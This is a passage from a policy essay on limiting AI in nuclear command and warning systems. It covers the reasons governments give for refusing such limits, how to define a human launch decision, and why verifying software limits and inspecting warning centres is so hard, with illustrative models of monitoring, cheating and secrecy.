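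None of this arithmetic applies to a rule on human control. China could safely promise that an officer will check every warning without first having 3,000 warheads, and the United States would not fall behind by making the same promise. Governments that link the two subjects do so for political reasons. A government may refuse to discuss AI because the other side wants the discussion and might make concessions to get it, or because holding talks during a war would make relations seem normal. France, the United Kingdom and the United States, for example, used their joint explanation to criticise Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine and China's secretive build-up. Those remarks concerned other resolutions, but the same diplomats would have to negotiate on AI.

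There is good evidence that governments can treat reducing the risk of a mistake separately from limiting weapons when they want to. After suspending New START, Russia said it would continue to notify the United States of missile launches under their 1988 agreement. China suspended arms control talks in July 2024, yet Xi accepted the Lima sentence four months later.

### Are the reasons pretexts?

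Many governments and campaigners believe that the nuclear powers simply want to avoid limits on their own actions. Egypt complained that Mexico had weakened its draft considerably to win agreement, yet the nuclear powers "still elected to turn their back". Iran, which voted for the resolution, said that some states put technological advantage ahead of collective security. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* warned that technology companies were already pushing into nuclear systems. The Observer Research Foundation, which is more sympathetic to nuclear deterrence, also concludes that the major powers opposed the resolution to avoid commitments that might constrain them later.

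Some evidence supports this reading. The United States changed its vote on military AI although the subject was nearly the same. Pakistan abstained on a demand for human control two months after asking the Security Council for something stricter. Mexico had also designed the resolution to be easy to accept, with no new body and no effect on the UN budget.

The reply is that officials who run nuclear forces have good reasons to be careful. They cannot describe a warning system in detail without helping someone deceive it. They also know that a vague text can become an accepted standard years later, with a meaning they never agreed to. A government that votes for a demand but cannot prove it has complied will face accusations that it can answer only by revealing secrets. A responsible official could hold all these views and still want humans to decide.

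How good the reasons are therefore depends on what a government is refusing. The table gives a rough assessment of each.

| Reason | Who has given it | Against a promise that only humans order a launch | Against limits on AI in warning systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong forum | Russia, United States | Weak, since any government can make the promise alone | Fair, because specialists should talk first |
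| Wording too broad or undefined | India, Russia | Weak, since the promise needs no definition of AI | Strong |
| Secrecy | Russia, and China and Pakistan in part | Weak, since the promise reveals nothing | Strong, above all for small arsenals |
| Loss of a technological lead | United States | Weak | Fair where nuclear and conventional forces share systems |
| Distrust of sponsors or rivals | Mostly implied | Fair, since a rival might be lying | Strong, since cheating would be hard to see |
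| Linkage to other disputes | Russia openly, the others by their conduct | Weak, as Lima showed | Fair, since limits may affect the nuclear balance |

Caution about classified systems is therefore a legitimate reason to refuse inspections, and often to refuse detailed limits, but it is a poor reason to refuse to state a policy. France, the United Kingdom and the United States published their policies in 2022, including the part about informing a decision, and none has claimed that this exposed a secret.

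## Why are limits on AI in these systems hard to define, verify and agree?

Even if the nuclear powers dropped their objections to a binding limit on AI in nuclear and space systems, their officials would have to agree on which machines it covers, find a way for each side to check the others, and persuade whichever government thinks it is ahead to sign. Goodwill would help, but satellites still could not observe software, and showing a rival how a warning system works would still be unsafe.

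### What should the rule forbid?

A ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the easiest limit to announce, but its scope depends on how AI is defined. If the definition includes fixed alert thresholds, the ban would prohibit the way the American warning system detects launches. If it includes only trained models, the ban would allow those thresholds but prohibit a model that predicts when a radar part will fail, which is one of the least dangerous uses of AI.

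"NC3" is as hard to define as "AI". Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), the exercise of the president's authority over nuclear weapons, from the NC3 systems that carry it out. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many military networks outside NC3 feed into them. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the Institute for Security and Technology's proposals, calls NC3 architecture "a uniquely American concept". Other governments may never have grouped these systems together. They would have to decide which ones count as NC3, and explaining that decision would reveal how the systems connect.

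A ban on launch decisions by machines needs neither term, but it does need to define what counts as a human decision. A leader might switch on a system on Monday that fires automatically on Thursday, or an officer might have 20 seconds to approve a launch message written by software, with no other information. A useful text would require someone with authority to approve each launch after the event that prompts it, and to have time to question the evidence first. Even then, the ban would not apply to a president who believed a false warning and ordered a launch.

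A rule on decision support would address false warnings. It could require officials to tell a leader which parts of a warning or recommendation came from AI, and to check any warning against a source that uses different software. Shanahan recommends similar disclosure when generative AI contributes to the assessments behind American nuclear options.

The label could easily get lost, though. One analyst might ask a language model to summarise 40 reports, a second might rewrite the summary, and a third might put a sentence from it in the president's briefing. If all three follow the rule, the briefing will carry a label. But once most staff use such tools, almost all other documents will carry one too, and readers will learn to ignore it.

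| Example | No AI in NC3 | No launch decisions by machines | AI output labelled and warnings checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed checklist launches missiles after the leadership is dead | Covered only if fixed rules count as AI | Covered | Not covered |
| A neural network reports an attack and a president retaliates | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A language model outside NC3 summarises troop movements for the president | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, if anyone still knows a model wrote it |
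| A trained model reroutes a launch order around a jammed satellite | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A trained model predicts when a radar part will fail | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A ban on machine launches and a rule on decision support would together cover the most dangerous of these cases without restricting the harmless one. Wehsener and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments should regulate the technologies or the ways people use them. For nuclear command, the examples clearly support regulating uses.

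The use of AI is also a matter of degree. Horowitz and Kahn argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. Warning software also varies: it might only flag a heat source, or it might also classify it, estimate the target and recommend a response. A graded rule would fit real systems better, but it would give negotiators several boundaries to argue over instead of one.

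Canfil argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that making a rule more precise can make it harder to apply to new technology. Canfil ran a randomised experiment in which trained legal professionals wrote opinions on cases that varied in the novelty of the technology, the precision of the law and the political incentives. Canfil also examines novichok, a family of nerve agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban on using toxic chemicals as weapons had always covered these agents, although its lists of controlled chemicals did not name them until governments amended the lists in 2019. A rule on AI could similarly state a general duty and add a short list of examples.

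### What could the other side see?

Cold War negotiators mostly limited things that each side could count from outside. Chris McGuire, a former American arms control official, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first major agreement to rely on binding, intrusive verification. Before that, each government checked compliance almost entirely with its own satellites and other intelligence.

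Limits on software are harder to verify than limits on missile silos, which are large, fixed in place and slow to build. Engineers can copy software in seconds, and the same computer can run a permitted program today and a forbidden one tomorrow. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, finds that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than those on physical goods. A classified program on a few military computers would leak less than a commercial product, but the same secrecy would make it even harder for a foreign government to check.

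The INF Treaty solved a similar problem. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz use this case to explain why AI is different. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, but no accepted measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will do something harmful. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

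Inspectors could still check which program a computer was running. They could calculate the program's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with the one the owner had declared. A match would show what the computer was running that day, but not how the program would behave in a crisis or what ran on computers the inspectors never saw.

The number of systems makes verification harder. If a country had 100 relevant systems and a banned model in one of them, inspectors who checked 18 at random each year would have an 18% chance each year of visiting that system. With a day's notice, engineers could remove the model before the visit and put it back afterwards.

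Inspections also disrupt the work of the people who run the weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes the chief American negotiator of New START, who heard "loud and clear" from the armed services about this disruption. A missile base can postpone maintenance for a few days during an inspection, but a warning centre would have to keep working while foreign inspectors examined its computers.

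How closely a government needs to monitor a rival depends partly on what the rival could gain by cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the strategic weapons treaty signed in 1991. The assessment distinguished collecting information from judging whether a violation mattered militarily and having time to respond. In the paper's model, a rival that secretly breaks a pause on AI development keeps gaining until the other side has detected the violation and put its response into effect.

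Limits on software give other governments little time to detect a violation and respond. Engineers could install a banned model in a warning centre overnight. A government that secretly began a battleship in the 1920s would have needed years to finish it, so its rivals had time to notice and start building their own.

A hidden AI model that sorts warnings has less military significance than a hidden missile because it adds no weapons to threaten the other side. Its main danger is a mistake, which could kill people in both countries. A government might therefore accept much weaker checks on warning software than on missiles, although it might first learn of a violation when the software failed.

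### Enough openness, but not too much

Inspection can also harm the country that permits it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their mathematical model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. The monitor needs to see enough to deter cheating, but if it sees too much, it may learn how to win a war or an arms race and gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the agreement.

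A simplified version leaves out much of their mathematics. Let *m* be the chance that monitoring detects a violation, *G* what a state would gain by cheating, and *L* what it would lose if the other side caught it. The state will comply only if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

m × L ≥ G

The least monitoring that gives assurance is therefore m(min) = G ÷ L. Let m(max) be the most monitoring that the inspected state can safely allow. A deal exists only if:

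m(min) ≤ m(max)

As an invented example, suppose a state would gain 30 points by cheating and lose 50 if caught. Monitoring must then have at least a 60% chance of detecting a violation to deter cheating. If the state can safely allow inspections that detect up to 80% of violations, any detection rate from 60% to 80% will support a deal. If it can safely allow only 40%, no inspection plan will satisfy both sides. They could still agree on a narrower limit. If breaking that limit gained only 15 points, a 30% chance of detection would be enough.

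In the model, if inspections revealed nothing useful, the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could add inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile. The article's appendix shows that the main results also hold when both states can arm. The model therefore implies that distrust alone does not prevent arms control, but it assumes that enough access would make detection certain. That assumption is reasonable for missiles but doubtful for software, because inspectors could search every known computer and still miss a hidden copy.

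Governments could often verify limits on missile silos without inspections. Coe and Vaynman compare a failed American proposal in 1964 to freeze strategic forces with the first SALT agreement of 1972. They argue that satellites had improved enough by then for each side to count the other's launchers on its own. Outside monitoring more than sufficed to verify the limits, so neither side had to decide how much to reveal.

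The INF Treaty was harder to verify because the missiles it covered were carried on vehicles and could be hidden from satellites. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors could use them to study American stealth technology and radar. Negotiators later settled on intrusive inspections with continuous access to only one missile factory. A sensor at its exit would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, concluding that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power.

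A minimum distance between satellites is more like a limit on silos, because each side could check it with its own telescopes and radars. A limit on the satellites' software would be much harder to check, because a satellite keeping its distance under human control looks the same as one doing so automatically.

Limits on AI are especially hard to verify in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) software. Outsiders can see almost none of it, so checking compliance would require inspections, which could expose targets, communication routes or the kind of false signal that would fool a warning sensor. For the most sensitive systems, the amount of access a state could safely allow is probably close to zero. If so, even a small temptation to cheat would rule out a verified agreement, because inspectors would need more access than that.

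Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and at its Special Security Office. That office both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. A nuclear power that refused to open a warning centre could likewise be obeying every rule on AI, and its rivals might still assume it was breaking them.

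A state may also refuse inspections to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed them partly because they would show how low its military stocks had fallen. A country with outdated warning computers could have the same worry today.

Coe and Vaynman support their theory with these cases and other archival evidence. The arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending resulted from the problem of inspections. They also judge the danger of inspections largely from what officials said about it, and officials can exaggerate. Soviet leaders decided that their own generals had done so. Coe and Vaynman are too confident that Iraq and the United States would have avoided the 2003 war without this problem, since governments can have several reasons for going to war. But for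 NC3, an expert who read the code could almost certainly learn how to deceive the system.

### Could better technology solve this?

Better sensors and analysis can detect more violations without inspectors, but they can also extract more secrets from the same data. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better monitoring therefore does not always make agreements easier. In the simplified model, a better sensor makes m(min) easier to reach but may also lower m(max).

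Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this to a possible US-Chinese agreement on large AI training runs. A monitor who saw only how much computing power a laboratory used could combine that with satellite images, hiring and publications to infer the laboratory's schedule. A laboratory that fears such inferences shares less, which increases doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to ask for more information. Daley wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from other information and lets the inspected party check what the monitor has kept.

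Daley cites experiments that measured and reduced unwanted disclosure in six narrow verification tasks, but does not think they prove that a whole system could resist a determined government. Large training runs are also much easier to monitor than NC3 software, because they need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. A small model that sorts infrared images could need so little hardware that counting chips would not reveal it. The most developed ideas for verifying agreements on AI would therefore do little to verify limits on AI in nuclear warning systems.

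No technical advance can determine how much doubt about compliance a government should accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but science could not settle how many inspections were enough. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley warns that opponents of an AI agreement could likewise present every imaginable way to cheat as proof that verification is impossible.

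Governments reached 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s alone, but none in the 2000s (Uppsala University, 2026). Many of the officials who negotiated in the 1990s have presumably retired, so negotiators of a new agreement would have to rebuild practical knowledge as well as trust.

### Why wait until both sides have it?

Even a limit that both sides could check might come late, because secrecy hides who is ahead. Canfil argues in *Controlling Tomorrow* that states keep new technology secret so that rivals cannot copy it, but that this also makes it harder to judge how far behind the rivals are. By the time the leader learns that another state is catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in use. Canfil returns to the subject in a 2026 article, *The Opacity Trap: Why States Wait to Govern Emerging Technologies*.

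A made-up case shows how a sensible government could fall into this trap. Suppose the leader gains one point for each year that it alone has a weapon and loses one point for each year that both sides have it. Over ten years, it would gain six points if its rival were eight years behind and lose six if the rival were two years behind. A ban would give it zero points. If the leader thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival is eight years behind and a 40% chance that it is two years behind, it expects to gain 1.2 points and refuses the ban. If the rival was two years behind, the leader finds out when the rival tests its own weapon.

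Canfil develops the argument in a mathematical model of how states learn about each other during a competition, and tests it on two historical cases and on data about early agreements since 1850. The cases are weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea. Governments later restricted both, signing a treaty on nuclear weapons on the seabed in 1971 and one on the hostile use of environmental modification in 1977. The United States had already seeded clouds over enemy supply routes during the Vietnam War, so a government had tried at least some of the technology before the second treaty restricted it.

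Combining a model, close case studies and long-run data is stronger than using any one of them alone. But a list of agreements alone cannot show how many technologies states considered restricting but did not. Secrecy also cannot explain every delay, since Nixon kept MIRVs even though his officials warned that the American lead would be short.

Governments hide what AI they have installed in nuclear command and how well it works. The resulting uncertainty may not help them agree on limits. Two governments might accept a limit if each fears falling behind, but they would not if each expects to win.

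Perry World House cites *The Opacity Trap* on one obstacle to limits, the desire to stay flexible while a technology is new, but thinks people often overstate such obstacles. Its project still has to find out what China would accept.

McGuire is more pessimistic. He argues that past agreements on strategic weapons came either when the two sides were roughly equal or when one had concluded that it could not win. His main example of the second is the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States destroyed 846, after Soviet leaders decided they could not afford to continue the arms race. McGuire estimates that American AI laboratories are six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones, and he wants the United States to convince China that it will never catch up.

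That strategy could backfire if Canfil is right. A leader that expects its lead to last has less reason to accept limits, so the United States might stop wanting a deal just as China began to want one. However, McGuire is writing about AI development as a whole. A rule requiring a person to confirm an attack from two sources would not make either country lose its lead. It could make a government less confident that it could retaliate, because the second source might miss a real attack. Su and colleagues note that fear of missing a stealthy strike can push states towards more automation.

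### What could governments check instead of code?

Officers could show each other procedures without showing any software. They could build a mock warning centre, feed it an artificial alarm and let foreign officers watch the staff look for a second source. The centre would not need real sensor data or a real location. The demonstration would show that the staff knew the procedure and that it could work in the time available, but it could not prove that other staff would follow it in a real crisis.

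Verifying a ban on machine launches would also involve checking hardware. Inspectors could visit one missile silo and confirm that two people had to turn keys before a launch, and they might confirm that no cable linked a particular warning computer to a launch transmitter. But a state could have another route for its launch orders, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. Even if the visit provided good evidence about that silo, it would therefore be weak evidence about the whole force.

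If states declared their test standards, rivals would learn more about the software. The declaring states would have to promise new tests after every update, because a certificate for last month's version may be weak evidence about the current one.

Publishing test results would be riskier than declaring how the tests are done. Even pass-or-fail results can reveal a lot if a rival chooses the tests. Twenty such results can distinguish more than a million possibilities (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so a patient rival could search for the conditions under which a sensor fails. Governments should therefore declare how they test and keep the detailed results to themselves.

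Joint exercises could teach both sides how people react to these tools. Wehsener and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise in which players trusted human advisers more than machines. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it suggests that officers might ignore a useful machine as well as trust a faulty one. The policymakers also knew too little about AI to identify ways of evaluating it. An exercise with American and Chinese participants could test whether the two groups react differently to the same doubtful warning. Experts could try it before officials do.

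Scientists have also worked on verification before governments were ready to sign a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 ban on nuclear tests. Daley sees the group as a model for AI but thinks the work would have to go much faster. Another difference is that seismic waves from a nuclear test cross borders, so scientists in many countries could record the same event, while a computer in a warning centre gives off no similar signal.

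Fail-safe reviews could become reciprocal if two governments reviewed their own forces in the same year and exchanged short summaries. One might report finding and removing an unnecessary connection between a planning network and a launch network. The other could not check this, but would learn what kind of fault to look for in its own systems. The summaries would need enough detail not to look like propaganda, but not so much that they would help an attacker.

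Satellite tracking is the only one of these methods that could check compliance with a rule directly and continuously without the other side's permission. Several countries and private companies track objects in orbit, so a third party could often judge who was telling the truth about a close approach. Tracking would still have gaps, since ground telescopes need darkness and clear skies, and a small satellite may be hard to identify.

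### Is a promise nobody can check worth having?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the best historical argument against such promises. It banned a whole class of weapons without an inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, similarly argues that an AI agreement with China would bind only one side, because American courts and officials would enforce it at home while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it.

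Unverified promises have sometimes worked. In autumn 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev separately announced that they would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons from their forces. The two countries removed thousands of weapons from service without negotiating a treaty or arranging inspections, though the United States later accused Russia of not keeping all of its promises. But both governments had strong reasons of their own to act, especially the fear that the collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons.

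How much a government would gain by cheating in secret matters most. Hidden biological weapons could give it a military advantage, but a secret machine that launched nuclear weapons would be much less useful, because it could deter only attackers who knew about it. It might also fire by mistake. A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might still want one, as some Soviet officials did. But most governments would have good reasons to keep a promise to leave launch decisions to humans, even if no rival could verify it.

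A rival's signature on such a promise would not reassure a government very much. Because the promise is easy to make, a refusal can change the government's confidence more than a signature does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government is 90% sure its rival keeps humans in charge of launches. It expects 95% of states that do so to sign, along with 80% of those that secretly do not. The government's confidence would rise only to about 91% if the rival signed, but would fall to about 69% if it refused.

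The promise may have more effect inside the country that makes it. Military lawyers can cite it when they review a new system, procurement officials can write it into contracts, and an officer who objects to a dangerous design can point to something the president has said. This is less likely to work where the armed forces are secretive and junior officials dare not object, so the essay's complaint about unequal enforcement is partly justified. But the United States would lose almost nothing by obeying a rule against letting machines decide to launch while China ignored it, since American leaders already want humans to make that decision.

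An unverified ban on AI in warning systems could make both countries less safe, because a government that obeyed it might give up software that could have prevented a false alarm while its rival secretly kept using the same kind. A promise to confirm every warning with a second source would be more sensible, because a country that kept it would reduce its own risk of a mistaken launch whatever its rival did.

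The greatest danger of any such promise is that someone might rely on it too much. American officers could reasonably welcome a Chinese promise that people will check every alarm, but they should not conclude from it that an unexplained movement near a Chinese missile base is harmless, or that China could safely ignore an equally strange movement by American forces.
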